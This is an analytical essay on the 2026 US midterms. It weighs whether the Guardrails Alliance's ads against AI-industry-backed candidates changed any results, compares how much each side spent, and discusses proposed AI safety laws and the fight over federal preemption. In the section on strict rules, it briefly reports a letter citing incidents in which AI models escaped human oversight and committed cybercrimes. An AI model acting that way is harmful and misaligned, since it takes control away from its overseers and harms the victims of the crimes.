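On 7 October 2026, four weeks before the general election, the Guardrails Alliance announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three House candidates. They were Aaron Flint, a Republican running in western Montana; Jay Feely, a Republican running in the Scottsdale area of Arizona; and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat. Curi reports that the money was for digital ads, YouTube and streaming television, and that Leading the Future had backed all three. Guardrails later added two more Republicans to its targets, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and Laurie Buckhout, a House candidate in North Carolina.

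All five lost, which gave the group a record it could advertise, but there is little reason to think its ads caused the defeats. Four of the five were Republicans in a terrible year for their party, and the fifth was under an ethics investigation.

### The five races

| Target | Race | Guardrails' spending | Tech money behind the target | Outlook | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1 | Share of $1.2 million | $590,428 from Leading the Future | Highly competitive | Sam Forstag (D) |
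| Jay Feely (R) | Arizona 1 | Share of $1.2 million | Backing from Leading the Future | Leaning Democratic | Amish Shah (D) |
| Jimmy Gomez (D) | California 34 | Share of $1.2 million | Endorsement from Leading the Future | Battleground | Angela Gonzales-Torres (D), by 18.5 points |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1 | $612,000 | $509,000 from Leading the Future, in her primary | Competitive | Don Davis (D) |
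| Jon Husted (R) | Ohio Senate | Separate from the $1.2 million | More than $64 million from the crypto industry | State had trended Republican | Sherrod Brown (D) |

An equal split of the $1.2 million would have put $400,000 into each of the first three races.

Flint's defeat was the most surprising, judging by the history of the seat. Montanans had not elected a Democrat to the House since 1994. Forstag, a union leader and smokejumper, declared victory just after midnight, according to Thomas (2026), in *Democrat Sam Forstag Declares Victory in Montana’s Western U.S. House Race*. Still, Mabie and Fairbanks (2026), in *Democrat Sam Forstag claims victory over Flint in Western House flip*, call the race "highly competitive", so Flint was not certain to win. The industry's spending for Flint, as reported by Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*,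 was larger than an equal share of the Guardrails campaign's spending.

Feely, a former football player, was in a weaker position from the start. The Republican who held the Arizona seat was retiring. Feely's Democratic opponent, emergency room doctor Amish Shah, had lost to the incumbent only narrowly two years earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Amish Shah wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Experts had predicted that the district would lean Democratic, and Shah had a large lead the day after the vote, as Ryman (2026) reported in *Democrat Amish Shah holds commanding lead over Republican Jay Feely*. The Associated Press called the race for Shah that Thursday.

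In North Carolina, Guardrails spent more than the industry network it was criticizing, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). White also notes that Leading the Future's $509,000 helped Buckhout win her primary. The Guardrails ads ran months later, in the general election, when Buckhout was challenging a Democratic incumbent.

Ohio fits the group's purpose least well. Husted was defending the Senate seat that JD Vance had given up, against Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped unseat in 2024. The $64 million that White counts in the race came from crypto, not from AI super PACs. Andreessen Horowitz has funded both industries' super PACs, so Guardrails could point to a connection, but it took more explaining. Guardrails also had a minor role in Ohio. All of the $11.7 million that it and its nonprofit had raised by mid-October would have been less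 than a fifth of the crypto money.

In June, Adam Green described a plan to turn the industry's heavy advertising into a liability. But by October there was little advertising to use this way. Sledge found that the two big AI networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. So in most of these districts, Guardrails had to tell voters about a donor whose ads they had rarely or never seen, which is harder than telling them who funded ads they already disliked.

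### Four Republicans in a Democratic year

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. Many Republicans lost in races that Guardrails stayed out of, so judging the effect of its ads requires estimating how likely it was that all four of its Republican targets would have lost anyway.

Suppose each of them had a 70 percent chance of losing anyway, and that the four results were independent of each other:

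0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

Useless ads would then produce a perfect record about one time in four. The true chance is higher, because races in the same year move together. Suppose that half of all elections are good for Democrats, with each Republican 90 percent likely to lose, and half are ordinary, with each 50 percent likely to lose. The average is still 70 percent, but the chance that all four lose rises to 36 percent:

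0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.36

Because 2026 turned out to be one of the good years, the same assumptions give a 66 percent chance that all four would lose.

The 70 percent figure is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Suppose the ads raised each Republican's chance of losing from 70 to 75 percent, which would be a big success for a few hundred thousand dollars. If the results were independent, the chance of all four losing would rise from 24 to 32 percent. Four defeats would therefore be only 1.3 times as likely with effective ads as with useless ones, so they are weak evidence that the ads worked.

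Guardrails also chose its targets in October, when it could see which candidates were in trouble. At least two of them, Feely and Gomez, were in serious difficulty before the group announced its ads. A group can build up a flattering record by attacking candidates who are already likely to lose, just as it can by backing likely winners. White has criticized crypto super PACs for giving to candidates who are bound to win, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) criticizes Fairshake's claim to have picked winners in 86 of 93 races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

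A better test would compare the targets with similar candidates whom Guardrails left alone. Allies of Turning Point USA, a conservative group whose candidates mostly lost in three important states, defended the group with a comparison of this kind. In a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Turning Point USA Bet On the Midterms and Lost* (2026), they blame the unpopular war with Iran and point out that many Republicans without Turning Point's support lost by similar margins. If outside support neither helped nor hurt Republicans much, modest outside opposition probably had little effect either.

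Ohio offers a rough comparison of this kind. Guardrails had targeted only Husted there, but Republican candidates lost "all the way down the ticket" (Donaldson, 2026, *Ohio GOP endures bruising election night, after years of decisive wins*).

Both networks of AI super PACs backed candidates from each party. The table covers the races that Gage and Curi name and leaves out most safe seats.

| Network | Its Democrats | Its Republicans |
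|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Moskowitz won; Gomez lost to another Democrat | Graham, Flint, Buckhout and Feely lost |
| Public First | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener won | De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer lost; Ricketts won |

The candidates' party explains the results much better than their AI backers do. Eight of the nine Republicans lost, and no Democrat lost to a Republican. The Republicans supported by Public First, a network that wants more AI regulation, did almost as badly as those supported by the AI industry.

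### How much election ads persuade

Research on campaign advertising gives another reason for doubt. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments from American campaigns. Their best estimate was that contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and by the autumn they have heard most of the arguments.

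Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reached a similar result in 2020 with 59 survey experiments, in which they showed people real ads from the 2016 campaign. On average, an ad changed support for a candidate by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Even if that estimate is right and every voter in a district sees the ad, moving 0.7 percent of voters from one candidate to the other changes the margin by 1.4 points, enough to decide only a very close race.

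House candidates are less well known than presidential ones, and research on television advertising finds larger effects in lower-profile races. Kalla and Broockman also allow for exceptions, such as when a candidate has an unusually unpopular position and the campaign works hard to find the voters who will care about it. Taking help from AI investors might be such a position, but to benefit, Guardrails would have had to identify those voters in each district, and it started four weeks before the election.

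The other exception is contests where voters have no party labels to guide them, such as primaries and ballot measures. The experiments found that campaigns do persuade people in these contests, which included one of the five Guardrails races.

### Jimmy Gomez and the ethics investigation

In California, the top two candidates in the primary advance to the general election regardless of party. In the 34th district, both were Democrats. Gomez had held the seat since 2017, and Gonzales-Torres was a 31-year-old democratic socialist running for the first time. The national swing against Republicans couldn't directly decide a race between two Democrats, though angry voters may have been less likely to support incumbents.

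Campaigners had warned Gomez about AI money earlier than any of Guardrails' other targets. On 15 April, before Guardrails had registered, the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations wrote to Democratic members of Congress whom Leading the Future had endorsed. Their letter named Gomez and Representatives Clarke, Gottheimer, Liccardo and Subramanyam. The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) urged them to reject the endorsement because Leading the Future's donors included allies of President Trump and it wanted to override state AI laws. Of these five, Guardrails targeted only Gomez in its October ads, perhaps because his seat was the most vulnerable.

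The argument suited Gomez's opponent, Gonzales-Torres, who told voters she wanted to get "big money out of politics" and had pledged to refuse money from corporations and super PACs. A super PAC then paid for ads against Gomez. She didn't break her pledge, but she benefited from the kind of spending she opposed.

By the count released the day after the election, she led by 59.24 to 40.76 percent, according to *31-Year-Old Democratic Socialist Defeats Rep. Jimmy Gomez* (2026). In the June primary she had been well behind:

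| Candidate | June primary | November |
|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Gomez | 46 percent | 40.76 percent |
| Angela Gonzales-Torres | 30.7 percent | 59.24 percent |
| Four other candidates | 23.3 percent | Not on the ballot |

Gomez's 46 percent in the primary was already a dangerous result for an incumbent. If everyone who voted for the other four candidates had switched to Gonzales-Torres, she would have won by 54 to 46. She did better than that, so Gomez must have lost some of his primary voters, unless the change came from people who voted only in November.

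The obvious cause of Gomez's defeat is the misconduct investigation. CNN revealed it in June, and on 17 August the House ethics committee confirmed that it was reviewing allegations that Gomez might have engaged in sexual misconduct. Gomez admitted "personal mistakes" but said that any relationship was consensual and that he had broken no House rules. The New York Post's *Democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres unseats Jimmy Gomez in LA House race* describes the allegations as reshaping the contest. Rynning (2026), *Newcomer Gonzales-Torres defeats incumbent in California's 34th Congressional District race*, also mentions them at the top of the story, alongside the winner's politics. By 28 August the elections website Ballotpedia had listed the race as a battleground, almost six weeks before Guardrails announced its ads.

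The margin was too large for the ads to have decided the race. To reverse his 18.5-point defeat, Gomez would have needed more than 9 percent of all voters to switch to him, and no advertising experiment suggests that about $400,000 can move that many people. The ads may have added a little to the margin. Leading the Future's endorsement may also have hurt Gomez independently of Guardrails, since the challenger had been free to attack it herself since April.

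### Leading the Future's own record

Gage writes that Leading the Future "lost every competitive general-election race it entered", but the same guide lists one win outside safe seats, by Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, in Florida's 25th district. Both statements can be true only if that district wasn't competitive. Public First backed Moskowitz's Republican opponent, Scott Singer, which suggests that at least one well-funded group thought a Republican could win there.

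The network's record depends on which races count:

- It won none of three if the list is Graham, Flint and Buckhout, the races Gage treats as its competitive bets.
- It won one of four with Moskowitz included.
- It won one of six if the list also includes Feely and Gomez, whom the network had backed according to Curi.

It is also doubtful that the Buckhout race counts as a loss, since the $509,000 that White reports went into a primary that Buckhout won. All of these counts are unfavorable, but it is safer to say that the group lost most of its competitive races than that it lost all of them. In Florida 25, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the candidate backed by the network that wants lighter rules won. That result also counts against the view that voters rewarded the pro-regulation side.

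The network's largest defeat came in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs backed the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the network's spending at $4.8 million and White at nearly $4.1 million, which covers Graham's primary runoff as well as the general election. The newsletter Transformer's campaign finance tracker shows $3.2 million.

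Guardrails did not count Graham among its targets. The South Carolina race is probably the best evidence that a politician can use the AI industry against an opponent, but Andrews did this herself. Her nickname for Graham was about data centers, which people can see from the road, rather than the investors behind a super PAC.

The network spent little on races like these. It had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and had $34 million left, according to Sledge's analysis, as reported by Bot Mutiny. By the end of the campaign it had spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, according to a WIRED report cited by Stan. Other pro-AI spending did no better in close races. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, backed three Republican Senate candidates who lost, spending about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000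 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa.

### How much each side spent

Over the whole election cycle, super PACs that favored AI regulation spent $44.4 million on independent expenditures, about 1.6 times the $27.9 million that industry-side super PACs spent. Gage takes both figures from Transformer's tracker as it stood on 6 November.

The industry's total is probably too low. Tech Influence Watch, White's tracker, counts $79 million for all AI super PACs, $6.7 million more than Transformer. By July the same tracker already had Leading the Future at $24.7 million, as Citation Needed shows. Adding the $10 million for the general election gives:

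$24.7 million + $10 million = $34.7 million

That is $6.8 million above Transformer's figure for the industry's side, almost exactly the gap between the two trackers. The lower figure for Graham supports the same conclusion. If the industry's side spent $34.7 million, the other side still spent more, but the ratio falls to about 1.3 to 1.

Leading the Future's network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, but its super PACs had received only $75.8 million by July. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, probably received most of the rest. Adding the $50 million it held in August and its first $10 million ad campaign brings the total to about $136 million.

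Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the tracker takes its spending figures from the part of FEC filings that lists independent expenditures. Issue ads from a nonprofit don't appear there, and neither do salaries, polling or gifts to state committees. The super PACs also saved a lot. They finished the cycle with just over $20 million:

$75.8 million − $34.7 million − $20 million ≈ $21 million

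The remaining $21 million went on things other than federal election ads, such as the $3 million for a state committee in Florida. The true figure is higher if the network received more donations after July. So the industry's opponents bought more ads despite having less money.

Guardrails' known ads come to about $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of the $44.4 million that the pro-regulation side spent. The $2.1 million covers nearly $300,000 for Alex Bores, the $1.2 million announced in October and $612,000 against Buckhout. It leaves out the ads against Husted, which would raise the total somewhat. The Public First network and its allies account for most of the side's other spending. About $19 million of the $44.4 million had gone to supporting Bores.

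### Whether AI changed votes

Gage, citing Politico, reports that 56 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers were "a crucial or major factor" in their vote.

The wording makes the result look stronger than it is. It joins two subjects, so it counts both a farmer who objects to a data center next door and an office worker who fears losing a job to AI, though they might want different laws. It also combines the "crucial" and "major" responses. Respondents could call any number of issues major, because they didn't have to rank AI against prices, the war or anything else. AI ranked low in the Blue Rose Research poll, which compared many issues. Both results can be true if many people care about AI but few consider it the most important issue.

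The exit poll figure doesn't show which way AI pushed people, either. Someone who voted for a candidate to get a data center built would also call AI a major factor. The local ballot measures are more informative. Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures had no party labels, so the Democratic wave can't easily explain these results. But the votes were held in places where opponents were already organized enough to force them, and other towns might have been friendlier to data centers.

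That anger is real, but Guardrails needs anger at AI donors specifically, and California's results suggest that this was weaker. At least nine Democrats backed by tech companies won seats in the state legislature, according to Wolffe (2026), in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races*. The analysts in KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* attribute much of this success to the choice of districts, since the tech super PACs mostly supported Democrats in safe Democratic seats. They add that the money became a central issue in some races. Tech money can evidently hurt a candidate when someone makes an issue of it, but it usually did no visible harm.

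Money from outside the AI industry also failed in November. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Most of this money backed Republicans, so it would have done badly in 2026 even if nobody had known where it came from, though voters may also have been punishing rich people in general.

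### What the groups claimed afterwards

Guardrails was fairly careful not to claim success, telling TechCrunch, "Our goal is to make AI money politically toxic." Gage, who counts Guardrails among the "AI Populists", goes further and writes that this faction "ran the table", winning 11 out of 11. That count adds the five Guardrails targets to six chosen by Tomorrow Together, a super PAC led by veterans of Democratic campaigns. Husted is on both lists, so the 11 wins involved only ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Gage also warns that the money and the Democratic wave "are hard to separate", which describes the results better than the count does.

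Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which is a reasonable description of how Leading the Future did. Public First's co-leader Brad Carson also said, "We showed our might." That is harder to defend, because Public First aimed to win allies in both parties and most of the Republicans it backed lost. The winning Democrats it backed included Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado, but also Scott Wiener in San Francisco, where a Democrat was certain to win.

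Chow's claim that opposition to data centers helped shape key races gives AI more credit than the other evidence supports. South Carolina's may well have been one such race, because the candidate put the issue at the center of her attacks. Nationally, though, a president's party usually loses seats in the midterms, and this president was fighting an unpopular war, so Democrats would surely have gained many seats even if nobody had mentioned AI.

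Leading the Future did not accept that it had failed, saying it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future's super PACs still have $20 million, almost ten times what Guardrails is known to have spent on ads.

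## The laws the group wants, and their prospects after the election

The Guardrails Alliance has been much clearer about which candidates it opposes than about which laws it wants. Its published aims are broad, and its firmest position on a specific bill is that it opposed one that would have overridden state AI laws. Other organizations have written the detailed demands. A leading proposal for a federal AI law now comes from a Democrat whose earlier bill Guardrails Action opposed.

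### The group's published aims

The *Who we are* web page has the fullest list of Guardrails Alliance's aims. On it, the group calls for accountable AI, a democracy that isn't for sale, priority for workers, protection for children, rights for communities near data centers, and benefits for everyone. The page may be a draft, but it is probably the group's own work, because its promise to follow the money matches what the group's spokesperson said at the launch.

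The group gives a poll result or a piece of news under each heading instead of a rule. For example, 69 percent of voters don't want to leave AI development to a small group of tech companies, and 8 in 10 parents want more guardrails for their children. Some of the evidence doesn't fit its heading. The only evidence the group gives on money in politics is that nearly 8 in 10 Americans have heard at least a moderate amount about AI. The most useful result for a lawmaker is that 53 percent of Republicans think the government has done too little, because a federal law will need some Republican votes.

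These aims are all too general to write into a bill, which must specify who is covered, what they must do, by when, and what happens if they don't. "Children must be protected" could mean age checks for chatbots, a ban on certain products or a right for parents to sue.

Groups with similar concerns have been more precise. In July 2026 The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) asked a House Democratic commission on AI to support mandatory bias testing and "disparate impact" liability, which can make a company responsible when its hiring software disadvantages one protected group more than others, even unintentionally. Both ideas could go into a bill with little further work. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) sets out a coalition's concerns that workers in general will face discrimination and lose rights as employers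 adopt AI. The Future of Life Institute, better known for warning about catastrophic AI, also signed the coalition's letter, so advocates for the two causes can evidently work together.

The group's page about Leading the Future's donors gives a better idea of what it means by accountability. Its "charges" against Greg Brockman include opposing mandatory outside audits and California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required such audits and the ability to shut a model down. The charges are poor evidence about Brockman, but they suggest that whoever wrote the page wants audits and regrets the bill's failure.

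### Two letters

On 7 October, Guardrails Action and other progressive groups presented candidates with a letter listing their demands on AI and threatened to oppose any who would not commit to safety regulations. Gold's story about the letter appeared seven minutes before Curi reported the super PAC's $1.2 million ad campaign, so the organizers presumably meant politicians to read the two together.

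The value of such a commitment depends on its wording. Leading the Future also says it supports federal regulation, and a candidate could sincerely promise "safety regulations" and then vote for a weak law that overrides stronger state ones. A commitment to vote for a particular bill, or against any bill that overrides state law, would be much easier to enforce.

Guardrails Action was among more than 130 organizations that wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 to oppose the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to a copy of the letter posted by Check My Ads, an advertising industry watchdog. UltraViolet Action, one of the super PAC's funders, also signed. The bill is from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Demand Progress, the advocacy group that organized the letter, said the bill would stop states from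 regulating AI.

The signers were open to a national law. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026) quotes their main request: "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." The page is dated 18 June, the day the Guardrails Alliance introduced itself to voters with ads about billionaires. Its sister organization was therefore on record that day with a fairly exact view of how federal and state law should fit together.

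### The RAISE Act as a working example

The RAISE Act is the best example of how such a law works in practice. As amended, its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These thresholds cover the largest AI companies and exclude nearly all start-ups.

A covered company must publish its safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning of them. The law also created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to publish reports assessing the developers. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to file a required report or makes false statements. According to Wimbish, penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

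Those fines are small for companies of this size. Even for the smallest company covered, the larger fine is a tiny part of a year's revenue:

$3 million ÷ $500 million = 0.6 percent

A $3 million fine is 0.015 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The law probably works more through publicity than through fines, because if a company hides an incident, the attorney general may describe it in court. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, lists the act as a business risk in its corporate filings, according to Wimbish. That is weak evidence that the company fears the act, because lawyers list almost every new law as a risk.

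The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was considerably tougher than the law Governor Hochul signed. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The signed law has no such ban, so a company largely chooses its own safety protocol and must describe it honestly. In December 2025 Transformer ran the headline "Hochul guts the RAISE Act", while Wimbish writes that she only attempted to gut it and that the result went further than California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Both descriptions are defensible, because Transformer compares the law with the original bill and Wimbish compares it with California's law.

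| | RAISE Act, New York | SB 53, California |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | December 2025 | September 2025 |
| In force | From 1 January 2027 | Since January 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Reports go to | Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
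| Largest fine | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

New York's law is stricter on deadlines and repeat offenses, but the two laws are otherwise similar. Neither requires a company to let outsiders test its models. Illinois has since enacted the country's first law requiring annual independent safety audits of the leading AI developers.

### A floor or a ceiling

The dispute over preemption is about whether states could keep AI rules stricter than the federal ones, such as the Illinois audits. Suppose Congress passes a law that only requires developers to publish safety protocols. Illinois could keep its audits if the law allowed states to require more. Otherwise, the audits would end and no federal ones would replace them.

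Leading the Future wants a single national framework, while Guardrails Action has signed a letter calling for a federal floor, which states could exceed. Some critics of Leading the Future think children would lose most if federal law barred stricter state rules. In its April letter to Democrats, The Tech Oversight Project argued that preemption would eliminate state laws protecting children and teenagers from dangerous AI products. Both sides say they favor protecting children online, but they could agree on a federal rule for children's chatbots and still disagree over whether California may have a stricter one.

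The two sides are further apart on who should set the safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group for AI safeguards, published a 16 September 2026 letter to Senate leaders with three minimum demands: the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI; independent auditors should have to evaluate the models; and states should keep the right to add their own rules. Twenty organizations and five individuals, including Bores, signed the letter.

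Leading the Future has accepted much less than this. It supports the final version of the RAISE Act, which leaves the choice of standards mostly to the companies. The common ground is therefore disclosure, since both sides can accept a law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report incidents.

Neither Guardrails organization signed the September letter, possibly because the letter was mostly about "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", while the Guardrails Alliance talks more about billionaires, jobs and children. The Alliance's named donors at OpenAI work on the kind of risk the letter describes, so they may have wanted it to sign. The missing signatures may also mean nothing, since groups often miss letters they agree with, and at least five of the organizations that signed with Guardrails Action in June also signed this one.

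Liability is the least settled of the main issues. Under the RAISE Act, the state collects the fines, and people harmed by an AI system gain no new right to sue. The September letter contains no request for one either. A strict liability law would make a developer pay for damage its model caused even if the developer had been careful. That would worry companies far more than a $3 million fine, and Leading the Future would almost certainly oppose it. The slogan "AI must be accountable" might be a call for strict liability, but it could also mean a duty to publish reports.

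### What strict rules could cost

Besides its arguments about China and conflicting state laws, the Leading the Future side objects that regulation protects established companies, according to Gage. The objection is a serious one because much of the cost of complying is the same for small and large companies. If audits, lawyers and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1 percent of it on compliance, and one with $20 billion spends 0.025 percent. New York and California address this by exempting smaller companies, but exemptions work less well for binding safety standards. The danger comes from what a model can do, so a strict law would have to cover a powerful model even from a company with hardly any sales. The objection is therefore much weaker against the RAISE Act than against the September letter.

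The argument about fifty sets of rules has become stronger. After California passed SB 53, a software trade association said Congress should advance a unified national framework, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. State laws hardly formed a patchwork at the time, and New York then rewrote its own law to resemble California's. But Illinois now requires audits, and California is about to certify its own independent evaluators, so a developer could soon face several inspections of the same model. A federal floor doesn't prevent that, since any state can add its own requirements. States could reduce the burden by accepting each other's auditors, and if the federal rules were good, fewer states would write their own.

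The best-known reply on China is *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), published on 1 December. It calls the argument "debunked" because California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January and the state is still home to many of the world's top AI companies. This is a good answer to the claim that even basic transparency would make America lose its lead, but it is little evidence about stricter rules. Companies have had to publish safety plans for only eleven months, and none would move its researchers out of San Francisco to avoid doing so. A law that let the government hold back a model for months could slow American companies in a way SB 53 does not.

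Supporters of strict rules can reply that some delay is the purpose. The signers of the September letter point to incidents over the summer in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They add that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. Some conservatives also want strict rules. Humans First, a conservative group, urged President Trump in May to back mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous models before release, and it compared them with aircraft, which must pass certification, according to Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. The comparison is fair in one respect, since Americans built a leading aviation industry under strict safety rules. But regulators know much more about why aircraft crash than about how an advanced model might fail.

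The case for mandatory reports and independent audits is stronger than the case for government approval. Reports and audits cost little compared with what these companies spend, and lawmakers need the information to judge whether stricter rules are worthwhile. Approval could prevent a disaster that an audit would only document, but it requires a government office that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Trahan acknowledges this difficulty, writing that oversight is only as strong as the people and tools behind it.

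### Federal legislation in early December 2026

Congress had still not passed a general law on advanced AI. The main proposal was the FRONTIER Act, a bill with safety and transparency requirements that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the summer. Republicans keep control of both chambers until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

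Trahan says she is updating it. The new version would put independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and require developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents. If a developer failed to deal adequately with a catastrophic risk, the government could order specific corrections or pause the model. The new version also takes account of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

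This goes far beyond the RAISE Act and comes close to the September letter's demands on standards and audits. If officials can pause a model because its developer hasn't done enough, they need some view of what counts as enough, and that amounts to a standard even if the law leaves the details for later.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted on the morning after the election that Congress would pass something stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He expected the law to set demanding safety standards, require the most powerful models to pass tests and win approval, and override fewer state laws. He thought strict liability or limits on data centers were also possible. He based these predictions partly on the seats Democrats looked likely to hold, 56 in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House.

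| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 29 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists seven Senate seats that Democrats took from Republicans, according to early counts. Those gains would bring their side from 47 seats to 54, so the party would need six Republican votes to end a filibuster and 13 to override a veto.

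Finding four or six Republican senators seems quite possible. In 2025 all but one senator voted to strip a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. But that vote preserved existing state powers, which a Republican can defend without wanting new federal duties for companies. Finding 11 or 13 Republicans to vote against a president of their own party would be much harder, so a strong bill realistically needs President Trump's signature.

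Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because the defeat could lead him to replace his advisers and because AI companies are softening their opposition. A veto seems at least as likely. On 29 September the White House announced an accord with AI companies that relies on company-run safeguards, outside audits and board oversight. Franzen reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, circulated language that ended up in it. Trump could argue that the accord makes a law unnecessary, although its text leaves room for later legislation. Greg and Anna Brockman also sat with him at a fundraising dinner in mid-October, which suggests that he was still listening to the industry's donors. A strong law therefore seems very unlikely in the first few months of 2027.

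Democrats could also attach AI rules to legislation the president badly wants, such as the annual defense bill, because a president has to sign or veto a bill as a whole. The White House used the same tactic when it tried, and failed, to add a ban on state AI laws to a defense bill.

The president also can't veto everything a new majority does. Democrats can investigate the administration's dealings with AI companies, and the Senate can reject the president's nominees. State laws don't need the president's approval either. Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge states' AI laws, but the states can defend them in court. Trahan reports that New York's governor now wants to build on the RAISE Act, a considerable change from a year earlier.

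### What the winners have taken up

There is no public sign that any winner has adopted Guardrails Action's demands as a package. Several Democrats have taken up parts of the agenda, mostly without evident help from the group. The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office covers most of the group's themes, including chatbots that exploit children, software that decides whom to hire and fire, and data centers that raise electricity prices.

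The Guardrails Alliance's closest ally on money in politics is Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus. In October, Casar urged all Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires and said the effort to make a leading AI super PAC "as toxic as AIPAC" was having an effect, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026). His approach is nearly the same as the group's own strategy, but it concerns who funds campaigns and doesn't specify which AI law to pass.

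The new majority may also be divided. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to fracture because many types of Democrats won, with little consensus among them. A senator from Kansas answers to different voters than a democratic socialist from Los Angeles. Some members will care most about electricity costs, others about jobs or catastrophic risk, and a bill that tries to cover all of these will attract more opponents.

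Such a split would hurt the Guardrails Alliance most on preemption. The obvious way to win Republican votes, and perhaps Trump's signature, is to pair strong federal standards with preemption of some state laws. Brad Carson of the Public First network has already accepted such a bargain in principle. Guardrails Action has signed a letter against a federal ceiling on state rules, but it could support a compromise that overrides only state laws on the same narrow subject as the federal standards and leaves rules on children, hiring and data centers alone. If it refuses any preemption, it may end up opposing the strongest AI safety bill that can pass.
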